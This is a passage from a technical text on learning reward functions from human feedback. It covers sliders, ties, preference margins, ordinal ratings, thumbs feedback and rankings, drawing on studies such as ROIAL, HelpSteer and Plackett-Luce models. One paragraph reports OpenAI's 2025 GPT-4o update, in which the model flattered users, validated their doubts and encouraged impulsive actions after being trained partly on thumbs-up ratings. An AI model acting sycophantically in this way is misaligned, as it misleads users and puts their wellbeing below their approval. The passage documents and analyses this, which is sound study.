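All of these comparisons used the same noise, σ = 0.1, for both formats. Under that assumption, a three-way answer is almost the same as a slider answer rounded more coarsely. Rounding can't add information, so the simulated slider was almost certain to do better on the same questions, and the simulation could only show by how much.

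Giving both formats equal noise accounts only for errors in judging the drives. Someone using a slider also has to translate that judgment into a position, and may be stricter at the start of a session than at the end. An additional simulation raised the noise to σ = 0.3 for both formats, and the slider still improved alignment and reward. A more useful test would have increased the noise for the slider alone until its advantage disappeared.

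The pilot trials don't settle the matter either. Three people answered slider and three-way questions, and σ = 0.35 gave the best predictions when the researchers pooled both kinds of answers. That is much noisier than the main simulation, and it means a labeler who intends to stop halfway toward A would end up on B's side about 6% of the time. Because of the pooling, the estimate doesn't show whether people are less precise with a slider.

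### Sliders with people

Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies in which people taught a Fetch robot to serve a drink. Participants watched pairs of videos online and judged them on the choice of drink, the position of a pan, the path of the arm around or over it, and the height and speed of the movement. In the first study, 18 people each answered ten three-way questions chosen at random, ten slider questions chosen at random, and ten slider questions chosen by information gain. In the second, 14 people each answered ten three-way questions and ten slider questions, all chosen by information gain.

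Each participant also answered ten more slider questions that the learner didn't train on. In both studies, rewards learned from slider answers predicted these significantly better than rewards learned from three answers. With information gain, the average log-likelihood was −28.8 for the slider and −46.0 for three answers (higher is better). If the logarithms are natural, the slider-trained model gave each held-out answer about 5.6 times as much probability on average.

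Testing on slider answers could favor models trained on them, partly because these answers reveal α. The researchers therefore repeated the first study's analysis, testing on a mixture of slider and three-way answers, and the slider kept a significant lead. But the absolute scores are poor. Giving all 21 positions the same probability would score about −30, assuming natural logarithms. The slider-trained models were barely better than that with information gain, and clearly worse with random questions, at −36.2. The models trained on three-way answers scored −46.0 and −51.2, so they must have given high probability to many wrong positions. The researchers suspect that their noise model is inaccurate.

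The better predictions didn't lead to clearly better robot behavior. Participants rated the best trajectory under each learned reward from 1 to 5. When questions were chosen at random, the three-answer format scored 3.9 and the slider 3.6. When they were chosen by information gain, the slider scored 4.5 and the three-answer format 4.2. Neither difference was significant. Ten questions in either format were probably enough to find a good trajectory among the 120 available. A slider may matter more when the robot has to rank mediocre options correctly, for example because its top-ranked trajectory is blocked.

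Participants rated three-way questions significantly easier than the slider, at 4.5 against 3.8 in the first study and 4.6 against 3.6 in the second. They didn't find the slider significantly more expressive, although that was the reason for introducing it. The case for a slider therefore depends on what the learner gains from it, because users found it slightly harder and got no measurable improvement in the robot's behavior in these studies.

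### Ties in neural reward models

Neural reward models usually start from Bradley-Terry, which has no probability for a tie. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless let contractors mark two clips as equally good, and counted such an answer as half a vote for each clip. The training loss for a tied pair is then

−½ log P(A) − ½ log P(B)

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when both clips have the same reward, and rises to 1.13 when the rewards differ by 2. Training therefore pulls the rewards of tied clips together, and no one has to choose a δ. But the model can't predict how often people will report a tie, so when a labeler prefers one clip, it doesn't learn from their decision not to call the clips equal.

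The contractors could also say that they were unable to compare two clips, and the researchers left those pairs out of the training data. This keeps incomparable pairs separate from equal ones. It could still bias the reward model if people give up mainly on certain kinds of behavior, because the model would then have few examples of that behavior.

For some experiments, Christiano and colleagues replaced the contractors with a program that picked the clip with the higher true reward. In Atari games, where points are rare, both clips often scored zero and the program reported a tie. The researchers considered ties quite informative as long as they weren't too common.

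Language-model training often dropped the tie option. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained its reward model on labelers' comparisons of two summaries of the same post. The loss used only which summary won, so a narrow win counted the same as an obvious one. On a sample of these comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably comes from pairs in which neither summary was much better.

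*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) analyzes how a reward model is affected when labelers have to choose between responses they consider tied. It uses a formula that the statisticians Rao and Kupper published in 1967. Liu and colleagues believed they were the first to apply it to human preferences, but *Asking Easy Questions* had already used the same formula, with exp(δ) in place of θ.

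Liu and colleagues assume that labelers who would have reported a tie flip a coin to pick a winner. Each response then gets half of the tie probability, and a Bradley-Terry model trained on the answers underestimates the difference in reward. At δ = 1, it learns a difference of 0.40 when the true difference is 0.5, and 1.67 when it is 2. This distorts the rewards rather than just rescaling them, because small differences shrink by about a fifth while large ones shrink by a smaller proportion, with an error of at most about 0.43. Liu and colleagues correct for this by building the expected error into the training loss.

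It is a strong assumption that labelers flip a coin. If they instead pick whichever response seems slightly better, the threshold model predicts exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the bias disappears. Labelers probably do some of each, depending on how tired they are and how similar the responses look.

Close pairs seem to be common. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about chatbot responses. In one pair, a user asks for help with a running routine, and both responses only ask what kind of running or program the user wants. The average reward across the ten models was almost the same for both responses. When Liu and colleagues had language models add tie labels to such a dataset, training with the tie formula beat training without it, but they had no human tie labels to test it on.

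*Reward Lightning* (2026) applies the same idea to a reward model for generated videos. The researchers found that the standard loss often gives tied videos clearly different rewards, while a loss with a tie probability keeps their rewards close and preserves large differences for clear wins. They fixed the tie parameter at 5, which in Rao and Kupper's formula means that people call two equally good videos tied 67% of the time. Estimating the parameter from the labelers' answers would avoid guessing it.

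### Degrees of preference in language models

For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models from Meta, annotators graded their preferred response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The last grade covers both near-equal responses and annotator uncertainty, so the reward model can't distinguish the two. The reward models agreed with annotators most often on pairs graded "significantly better" and least often on pairs graded "negligibly better / unsure". Meta considered accuracy on clearly different responses the most important for improving the chat model.

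The grades entered training through a margin m, which is larger for stronger preferences:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m)

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−x)), not the slider noise. Without a margin, the loss pushes two scores apart only weakly once the winner is well ahead. At a score difference of 3, the gradient is about 5% of its maximum. With a margin of 3, it is still 50% at that difference, so training drives the scores further apart when one item is strongly preferred.

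In a slider model, a position near the middle is evidence that the difference between two scores is small. In the margin loss, a "slightly better" grade only weakens the push to separate the scores, and doesn't stop the difference from growing too large. A margin that is the same for every pair also adds little information. The loss then matches the threshold model's formula for a decisive answer, with m in place of δ, but there are no ties to keep the scores close.

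Llama 2's margin could improve the helpfulness reward model's accuracy, especially on clearly different responses, according to the summary in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025). Nathan Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that Meta removed the margin from Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements, and that the field has no standard way of using preference strength.

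One alternative is to multiply the loss for each pair by the strength of the preference, as if the labeler had given a strong answer several times. Another, proposed by Chittepu and colleagues, is to ask which of two preferences is stronger. They argue that people who agree on which response is better may still give it different scores. If the labeler judges A's lead over B to be larger than C's lead over D, training uses the model's current estimate of C's lead over D as the margin for A over B.

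They tested this with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It computes the reward of a response from how much more likely training has made that response. The researchers had no human answers to their new question, so they derived them from scores that language models had given to each response. They built the questions in two ways: by pairing preferences at random, or by matching each preference with two weaker ones. For a model with three billion parameters, the results were:

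| Training method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Wins against the model trained without a margin |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 71.15% | – |
| Same margin for every pair | 71.18% | 54.9% |
| Margin equal to the score difference | 71.85% | 61.3% |
| Loss multiplied by the score difference | 72.05% | 53.7% |
| Which preference is stronger, random pairing | 71.09% | 62.4% |
| Which preference is stronger, matched with weaker ones | 79.97% | 57.8% |

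Matching every preference with weaker ones made the model much better at predicting close pairs but worse at predicting clear ones, and its responses won less often than those of a model trained with random pairing. This fits Meta's view that clear differences matter most. It also suggests that predicting more near-ties correctly can be a poor goal if their labels are mostly noise.

The margin from score differences had a win rate of 61.3%, nearly matching the best method's 62.4%. When GPT-4.1-mini answered the new question on a smaller set of 5,000 preferences, the gap widened to 62.2% against 56.9%. However, a reward model trained on the same kind of data judged the wins, and it agreed with GPT-4.1-mini only 69% of the time.

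People might find the question harder than the language models did. A labeler has to keep four responses or drives in mind and say which of two differences is larger. If the labeler has just compared both pairs, the extra answer may take only a few seconds. Otherwise the question doubles the reading, which already takes up most of the time when responses are long. With a slider, the labeler can give the strength of a preference while remembering only two options.

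## Ratings of a single trajectory

An ordinal rating is a label from an ordered set, such as bad, neutral or good, that a labeler gives to one trajectory. The labels have no fixed spacing, so the step from bad to neutral may be much larger than the step from neutral to good. On a ten-point numerical scale, by contrast, the step from 2 to 4 is supposed to equal the step from 4 to 6. A graded comparison, such as "slightly better" or a position on a slider, describes the gap between two trajectories rather than the quality of either.

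### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons don't show whether a drive is good in itself. Suppose a contented passenger values drive A at 2 and drive B at 3, and an unhappy one values every drive 4 units lower, which puts A at −2 and B at −1. With β = 1, both passengers pick B 73% of the time.

A label such as "very bad" means that a trajectory's reward is below some threshold. Once the learner has roughly estimated that threshold, it can avoid trajectories below it, including those that are better than everything else the labeler has seen. This is especially useful when a trajectory can hurt or frighten the labeler, as when the labeler is wearing an exoskeleton, a motorized frame that moves the wearer's legs.

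### A scale with thresholds

Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, learned which exoskeleton gaits people find comfortable. Their model divides the reward scale at a series of thresholds, b₁ < b₂ < …, with one label for each interval. Without noise, a labeler gives a trajectory label y if its reward lies between b_(y−1) and b_y. The lowest interval has no lower end and the highest has no upper end, so b₀ is −∞ and the last threshold is ∞. With noise, the probability of each label is

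P(label y) = g([b_y − R(ξ)] / c) − g([b_(y−1) − R(ξ)] / c)

The first term is the probability of label y or lower, and the second is the probability of a label below y. The link function g rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues used the logistic function for g. A larger c means noisier labels, so c corresponds to 1/β.

With three labels, thresholds at 0 and 2, and c = 1, the model gives these percentages:

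| Reward of the drive | "Bad" | "Neutral" | "Good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| −1 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| 1 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| 2 | 12% | 38% | 50% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% | 73% |

Suppose the car assigns equal probability to the contented and the unhappy passenger and asks for a rating of drive B. A rating of "bad" raises the probability of the unhappy passenger from 50% to 94%, "good" lowers it to 6%, and "neutral" leaves it unchanged. On average, the rating yields 0.52 bits of information about which passenger is in the car, whereas a comparison yields none.

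Ratings can also miss differences that comparisons detect. If a passenger values two drives at 5 and 6, they will rate both "good" at least 95% of the time, but will pick the better one 73% of the time in a direct comparison. Li and colleagues therefore collected both ratings and comparisons.

The threshold model of ties uses the same formula with three labels and thresholds at −δ and δ, applied to the difference R(A) − R(B) instead of a single reward. Ratings don't establish an absolute zero either, because adding 4 to every reward and threshold leaves the probabilities unchanged. But they do determine where a reward lies relative to the thresholds, which is enough to separate acceptable trajectories from unacceptable ones.

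### Finding comfortable gaits

The study used Atalante, an exoskeleton that the company Wandercraft designed for people with complete paralysis of the legs. It has 12 motorized joints. The researchers varied the gait's step length, step duration, sideways pelvis tilt (roll), and forward or backward pelvis tilt (pitch). These had 10, 7, 5 and 5 possible values, which gave 1,750 gaits, far too many for anyone to try.

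The learner modeled the reward with a Gaussian process, which gives every gait an expected reward and a standard deviation that measures the remaining uncertainty. The model assumes that similar gaits have similar rewards, so a "bad" label for one gait also lowers the expected reward of gaits like it. Li and colleagues set the thresholds and the noise in advance because estimating them during learning would have taken too much computation.

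To choose the next gait, the algorithm draws 500 at random and keeps those that satisfy

expected reward + λ × standard deviation > b₁

where b₁ is the upper end of "very bad". Among these, it picks the gait with the highest information gain. Suppose b₁ is 0 and λ is 0.45, the value in the experiment. A gait with an expected reward of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.15 and stays in. If labels for similar gaits reduce the standard deviation to 0.4, the score falls to −0.12 and the algorithm stops considering that gait.

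A positive λ therefore lets the learner try doubtful gaits, so it learns where acceptable gaits end partly by trying unacceptable ones. Methods for safe exploration usually exclude doubtful options because they assume a single bad trial could be catastrophic, but Li and colleagues judged an occasional uncomfortable gait tolerable. In their simulations, lowering λ led to fewer very bad gaits. Even at λ = −0.45, which excludes doubtful gaits, the learner predicted answers about acceptable gaits roughly as well as it did without restriction.

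Three people without disabilities each walked 40 gaits, 30 for training and 10 for validation, without knowing when the validation began. They gave every gait one of four labels:

- "Very bad" meant that they felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat the gait.
- "Bad" meant that they disliked it but didn't feel unsafe or uncomfortable.
- "Neutral" meant that they neither liked nor disliked it and would try it again.
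- "Good" meant that they liked it and would keep walking with it for a long time.

After each gait except the first, they could also say whether they preferred it to the previous one, which added a comparison without any extra walking.

Most of the predicted labels in the validation trials were within one category of the label the person gave, although the learner had tried less than 2% of the gaits. But this test is easy to pass with four labels. A learner that always predicted "neutral" would be within one category of every answer except "very bad", and the researchers excluded gaits they expected to be very bad.

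All three people strongly disliked gaits at the lowest settings of pelvis roll and pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. Pitch most influenced the ratings of the one person who had never used the exoskeleton, while roll and step duration most influenced those of the two experienced users. Three people are too few to tell whether experience or individual taste explains the difference. Li and colleagues add that firm conclusions about gaits would require larger studies with paralyzed patients.

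Li and colleagues also list the high noise in the ratings as a limitation, and suspect that it depends on the user's experience and on the order of the gaits. More than four labels could have given more information per answer, but they expected this to increase the mental effort and make the labels less reliable. In simulation, they assumed more noise for ratings than for comparisons, because users must remember all previous gaits to rate consistently, but only the last two to compare them.

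### Shifting standards

The main objection to ratings is that the thresholds vary. A labeler who has just seen several excellent drives may become stricter, and two labelers may mean different things by "good". Suppose a passenger's thresholds rise from 0 and 2 to 1 and 3 during a session. The passenger then rates a drive with reward 2 as "bad" 27% of the time instead of 12%. From the ratings alone, the learner can't distinguish this shift from a one-unit drop in every reward. Comparisons avoid the problem because stricter standards affect both drives equally.

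People use rating scales very differently. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) had eight participants rate 100 movements of each simulated robot they worked on, with as many labels as they liked. The participants chose to use anywhere from 4 to 12 labels, and some used a label only once. They often gave different labels to movements that scored similarly under the simulator's own reward function. Kharyal and colleagues see this as evidence that people care about things the reward function doesn't measure, but inconsistent rating could produce the same pattern.

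One remedy for shifting ratings is to tie each label to something the labeler can check. Li and colleagues did this by asking whether the user would walk with the gait again. A person's willingness to repeat a gait probably shifts less than their idea of a "7 out of 10". The study had no group that used labels without descriptions, so it doesn't show how much the descriptions helped.

Another approach is to fit the thresholds to each person. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) does this by matching the proportions of the labels. Suppose a labeler calls five of ten clips bad, three neutral and two good. The algorithm sorts the clips from lowest to highest by the reward model's current predictions and places thresholds halfway between the fifth and sixth clips and between the eighth and ninth. A more lenient labeler's ratings of the same clips would produce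 lower thresholds. This handles differences between people if each person's ratings get their own thresholds. It doesn't correct for drift, because the same thresholds apply to a person's early and late ratings.

Comparisons can supplement ratings for the same reason. In the exoskeleton study, a user who became stricter halfway through would give lower labels from then on, but the comparisons between successive gaits would stay the same. The learner would still need the ratings to locate the boundary of "very bad", so drift could affect its estimate of that boundary.

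### Ratings in reinforcement learning

White and colleagues trained neural reward models on ratings in the way that Christiano and colleagues had trained them on comparisons. The method rescales each clip's total predicted reward so that the lowest in the data is 0 and the highest is 1. If x is the rescaled total and a label's interval runs from l to u, the probability of that label is proportional to

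exp(−k(x − l)(x − u))

The exponent is positive inside the interval and negative outside it, so the label whose interval contains x is the most likely. The constant k sets how reliable the labels are. With five equal intervals and k = 30, a clip in the middle of the scale gets the middle label 62% of the time.

In a test of ratings against comparisons, 20 people taught a simulated robot to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing between pairs, in random order. They gave 14.0 ratings per minute and 8.7 comparisons per minute. Both formats had two possible answers, so each answer carried at most one bit, and the potential advantage of ratings in bits per minute came from speed. The clips lasted only one to two seconds, so choosing took up much of the time. People got through more clips per minute when comparing, about 17,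 because each comparison covered two clips.

On the running and swimming tasks, policies trained from ratings performed about as well as or better than those trained from comparisons. Participants found comparisons more demanding and felt less successful with them, although they liked both formats equally. White and colleagues report a clearer advantage for ratings among the three best participants on each task, but this is weak evidence because they chose those participants based on the results.

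More labels didn't always help. When one of the researchers trained the running robot, three to seven labels worked better than two or eight. In simulations with a walking robot, ratings with five or six labels worked better than comparisons, but with a four-legged robot, performance fell as the number of labels rose. The researchers suspect that the simulated labeler's evenly spaced thresholds caused the drop. They also warn that people may become less consistent as they tire, and that some labels may become rare as the robot improves.

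Kharyal and colleagues' method, R4, learns from ratings without fitting boundaries. It draws one trajectory with each label, ranks the trajectories by predicted reward and penalizes the mean squared difference between their ranks and labels. If three trajectories have labels 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. R4 uses a smoothed version of ranking so that small changes in the predicted rewards change the loss.

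Kharyal and colleagues object that White and colleagues' loss pulls trajectories with the same label toward the middle of that label's interval, erasing real differences between them. The threshold model has the same effect for every label except the lowest and highest. R4 lets rewards vary freely within a label as long as the labels stay in order. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the labels contain no errors and the model can represent the person's reward function, R4's loss is lowest for exactly those reward functions that put the labels in the right order.

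But R4 loses part of what distinguishes ratings from comparisons. Adding a constant to every predicted reward leaves the ranks and the loss unchanged, so the learned reward has no built-in boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. Anyone who wants one has to estimate it afterward from the rated trajectories.

In simulation, R4 achieved higher final performance than White and colleagues' method and three comparison-based methods on four of six tasks. All the methods used the same number of answers, so the comparison-based methods received feedback on twice as many trajectories. With the ratings from the eight participants, R4 also outperformed White and colleagues' method on both tasks. The participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but the study had no comparison condition, so it can't show that rating was easier.

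*Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on rating-based learning. It argues that ratings should also guide the robot's behavior directly, by pushing it further from low-rated examples than from high-rated ones.

### Ratings of language-model responses

In language-model training, the zero-point problem arises with every new prompt. A Bradley-Terry reward model compares only responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt leaves its predictions unchanged. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, point out that a response with a reward of 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one with a reward of 2 on another.

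NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets contain human ratings from 0 to 4. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) released 37,000 samples rated for overall helpfulness and four more specific attributes. HelpSteer2 has 21,362 responses, two for each prompt, rated by about 1,000 annotators. The reward model learns to predict the rating with a squared-error loss, which treats the labels as evenly spaced numbers. A threshold model would allow the step from 0 to 1 to differ in size from the step from 3 to 4.

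Annotators initially disagreed a lot about helpfulness, with their ratings scoring 0.465 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Clearer guidelines, additional annotators, reviews and the removal of unreliable annotators raised this to 0.706, and dropping the responses with the widest disagreement raised it to 0.791. Some of this increase was automatic, because the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most and excluded about half of all annotations. The guidelines alone may have raised agreement much less.

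*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings with preferences collected on the same pairs of responses. After rating both responses, annotators said which one was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid. Annotators disagreed on these graded preferences too, with agreement of only 0.489 before filtering.

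The researchers trained the same 70-billion-parameter language model on each kind of data and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known better response:

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Preferences, ignoring their strength | 91.5% |
| Preferences, with strength as a margin | 91.5% |
| Preferences, with the loss multiplied by strength | 92.7% |
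| Ratings first, then preferences with the multiplied loss | 93.7% |

The best model trained on ratings and the best trained on preferences alone performed too similarly to rank. Combining the two kinds of data gave a small further gain, perhaps because the preferences captured differences that the ratings missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The comparison is imperfect because annotators had already rated both responses when they chose between them. RewardBench also tests only choices within pairs, so it doesn't measure how well a model judges the absolute quality of a response.

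Developers can use a model trained on ratings to select training examples by keeping every response that scores above 3, which means "mostly helpful". A cutoff has no obvious meaning for the best combined model, whose rewards on the test responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 after a final adjustment that raised its accuracy to 94.1%. Ratings haven't replaced preferences even within the HelpSteer series, since *HelpSteer3-Preference* is again a dataset of human preferences.

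### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Chat services collect the simplest kind of rating, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed how to train a language model on these good/bad labels without pairing the responses. KTO computes a response's reward as direct preference optimization does. Training then pushes the reward above a reference point for good responses and below it for bad ones, using the same logistic curve as a threshold model with two labels. The reference point estimates how far the whole model has moved from its starting version, so it isn't the user's boundary between good and bad.

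For models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed methods that learn from comparisons. But many of its good/bad labels came from splitting existing comparisons, with the winner labeled good and the loser bad. The weaker of two excellent responses is then labeled bad, even though a real user might never rate it that way. These experiments show that KTO can learn without pairs, but not how well it works with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live service.

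On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that user feedback can favor more agreeable responses. It believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

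The update included several other changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, so OpenAI's account doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed. Thumbs ratings are still risky because they have no set definition. Users of the exoskeleton knew that "good" meant being willing to keep walking, but a thumbs-up can mean that a response was correct or that it was pleasant to read, and the reward model receives the same label in both cases.

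## Rankings of several trajectories

A labeler who sees four drives at once can pick the best one or rank all four. Both methods avoid the shifting standards of ratings, because the labeler only judges the drives against each other. Picking drive A as the best shows that it beats B, C and D, which covers three of the six possible pairs, while a full ranking also shows how B, C and D compare with each other.

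Bıyık also describes hierarchical choices, in which the labeler picks the best of several trajectories and then picks again among new ones that start where the chosen one ended. The second choice can show whether preferences depend on what just happened, for example whether a passenger becomes more cautious after a close call.

### A ranking as repeated choice

Picking the best of K trajectories fits the noisily rational model directly, with K options in the choice set instead of two. To extend the model to a ranking, suppose the labeler picks the best trajectory, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one is left. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices. If ξ₁ is the labeler's first choice, ξ₂ the second, and so on, then

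P(ξ₁, ξ₂, …, ξ_K | ω) = ∏ᵢ exp(β R(ξᵢ)) / [exp(β R(ξᵢ)) + exp(β R(ξᵢ₊₁)) + … + exp(β R(ξ_K))]

This is the Plackett-Luce model. With two trajectories it reduces to Bradley-Terry, and its first factor alone is the model for picking the best.

Suppose drives A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The labeler picks A first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.67. That leaves B and C, and the labeler picks B with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.73. The order A, B, C therefore has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. The same calculation gives the other five:

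| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 48.6% |
| B, A, C | 21.6% |
| A, C, B | 17.9% |
| C, A, B | 6.6% |
| B, C, A | 2.9% |
| C, B, A | 2.4% |

The longer a ranking is, the more likely it is to contain an error. Under the model, a labeler ranking six drives whose rewards are spaced one unit apart would get the whole order right only 13% of the time, even though they would pick the better of two neighboring drives 73% of the time. Most of the wrong orders are nearly right, so they are still useful evidence.

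The model also assumes that people rank drives from the top down. Someone who repeatedly removed the worst drive, with the same β, would give the order B, A, C with probability 18% instead of 22%. The model also uses the same β for every choice, although a labeler may order the last few drives less carefully than they pick the best one.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Rank breaking replaces a ranking with all the pairwise comparisons it implies. The order A, B, C becomes A over B, A over C and B over C. A ranking of K items gives K(K−1)/2 pairs. Software written for pairwise comparisons then needs no changes to use rankings.

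Each pair is valid evidence on its own. In the table above, A comes before B in three rankings whose probabilities add up to 73%, the same probability Bradley-Terry gives for two drives one unit apart. But the pairs aren't independent. If the labeler answered three separate questions about these drives, with a new judgment each time, the answers would form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, about 13% of the time. A ranking can't contain a cycle, because A over B and B over C imply A over C.

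Rank breaking turns a ranking of nine items into 36 pairwise comparisons. The ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, because nine items have only 362,880 possible orders, while 36 independent comparisons could carry up to 36 bits.

A learner that treats the pairs in a ranking as separate answers becomes too confident. Suppose one kind of passenger values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, another values them at 0, 1 and 2, and the learner considers both equally likely. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the ranking A, B, C makes the first kind 20 times as likely as the second, a probability of 95%. Counting the three pairs separately makes it 55 times as likely, or 98%. A robot that uses this overconfident belief to choose its questions could stop asking too early.

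Rank breaking is less harmful for a learner that only needs a single best estimate. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyzed a linear reward with known features and labelers who follow the Plackett-Luce model. They proved that fitting the full rankings and fitting the separate pairs both converge to the true weights, as far as the compared items can determine them. For both methods, the bound on the error halves when the number of rankings quadruples. With enough data, estimates from the full rankings have less random variation.

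Neither way of fitting protects against gaps in the data. The estimated reward can be far too high for an option that labelers rarely saw. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases with pairwise data in which a learner that always picks the option with the highest estimated reward does clearly worse on average than the best choice, however many answers it has. To correct for this, they lower the estimated reward of rarely seen options, and they proved that this method also works with rankings.

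### Learning several reward functions at once

Rankings can also show that the answers come from people who want different things. Suppose half the passengers rank three drives A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, and the learner doesn't know who gives which answer. In pairwise comparisons, every pair splits evenly, as it would if half the passengers ranked the drives A, C, B and half B, C, A, or if every passenger chose at random. Rankings distinguish the three cases because the first produces only two orders, the second produces two different ones, and random choice produces all six.

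The advantage comes from knowing that one person made all the judgments in a ranking. A learner could also link separate comparisons if it knew who answered each one. But *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) argues that sorting the data by person wastes some of it, because what the robot learns from one person could also apply to others with similar preferences. Sorting by person also fails when one person's preferences vary, as with a timid driver who becomes aggressive when in a hurry.

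Their model contains M reward functions, each with its own weights ω_m. An answer comes from reward function m with probability α_m, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability of a ranking is then

P(ranking) = α₁ P(ranking | ω₁) + α₂ P(ranking | ω₂) + … + α_M P(ranking | ω_M)

where each term on the right uses the Plackett-Luce formula with β = 1. After each ranking, the learner updates its belief about all the weights and proportions together.

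How long the rankings need to be depends on M. Myers and colleagues extend a 2016 theorem by Zhao, Piech and Xia to show that rankings of K trajectories are enough if

M ≤ ⌊(K−2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. For K = 6, the right side is 2! = 2, so rankings of six trajectories can identify two reward functions. For K = 8, it is 3! = 6. For K = 4 or 5, it is 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the rankings can identify two.

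"Identify" means that, except in special cases, an unlimited number of rankings would determine the proportions and the reward functions, up to a constant added to each reward. The theorem doesn't establish how many rankings a robot needs in practice. Its condition is sufficient, so shorter rankings may also work. In one simulation, Myers and colleagues learned five reward functions from rankings of six, which is well outside the guarantee, and their method still clearly outperformed the alternatives they tried.

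The engineer has to choose M, the number of reward functions, in advance. In a further simulation with five true reward functions, a learner that assumed seven predicted rankings about as well as one that assumed five. Only the learner that assumed a single reward function did significantly worse. Guessing too high therefore seems safer than assuming that everyone agrees.

### Lunar landings and bananas

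Myers and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. The first was LunarLander, a simple video game about landing a spacecraft, and they prepared 1,000 trajectories for it. In the second, a Fetch robot put a banana on one of three shelves. The top shelf had some space but usually held cooked meals, the middle one was for fruit but was full, and the bottom one had plenty of room but held toys. They produced 351 trajectories by varying the shelf, the speed, the grip on the banana and its final position.

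The first experiment simulated 100 pairs of labelers with different weights, who answered 15 randomly chosen queries of six trajectories each. The error of a model with two reward functions fell with more answers. A model with one reward function did not improve in the typical case, and its average error rose, mostly because of pairs in which the two labelers had very different preferences.

The researchers then compared ways of choosing the six trajectories, using 75 simulated pairs. In LunarLander, information gain needed about 35% fewer rankings than random selection to predict answers equally well, and about 60% fewer than volume removal. With the Fetch robot, it needed about 25% fewer than either. Its weight estimates were also significantly more accurate in LunarLander, but not with the Fetch robot.

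Twenty-four participants ranked LunarLander trajectories. Before each query, they received an instruction to favor either landing softly on the pad (60% probability) or staying in the air as long as possible (40%). The learner had no access to these instructions. Another 26 people worked in pairs on the banana task, watching videos of the real robot and following their own preferences. For each query, the software picked one member of the pair to answer, again with probabilities of 60% and 40%.

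Each LunarLander participant and each pair of participants in the banana task ranked 15 sets of trajectories chosen by information gain, 15 chosen at random, and ten more reserved for testing. In LunarLander, the learner predicted the test rankings as well from nine or ten sets chosen by information gain as from 15 random ones. In the banana task, matching random selection took about 10% fewer rankings with information gain. Learning was significantly faster with information gain in both tasks.

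These studies with people compared two ways of choosing rankings, so they don't show that rankings teach a robot more than pairwise comparisons in the same time. The LunarLander study also had exactly two goals because the researchers assigned them. The banana task is closer to a real household, but each group had only two people.

### Fewer viewings, more sorting

A ranking saves time because the labeler can watch each trajectory once. Asking about all 15 pairs of six drives separately would mean showing 30 drives instead of six. The three drives from the earlier example show what this saves. Suppose the learner knows that their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, but not which drive has which reward. With β = 1, the possible questions give these amounts of information:

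| Question | Drives shown | Information (bits) | Bits per drive shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two is better? | 2 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Which of the three is best? | 3 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| How do the three rank? | 3 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Which is better, asked separately for all three pairs? | 6 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

If watching trajectories took up all of the annotator's time, the ranking would be by far the best question. Three separate comparisons give slightly more information in total because each one involves a new judgment, but they take twice as much watching.

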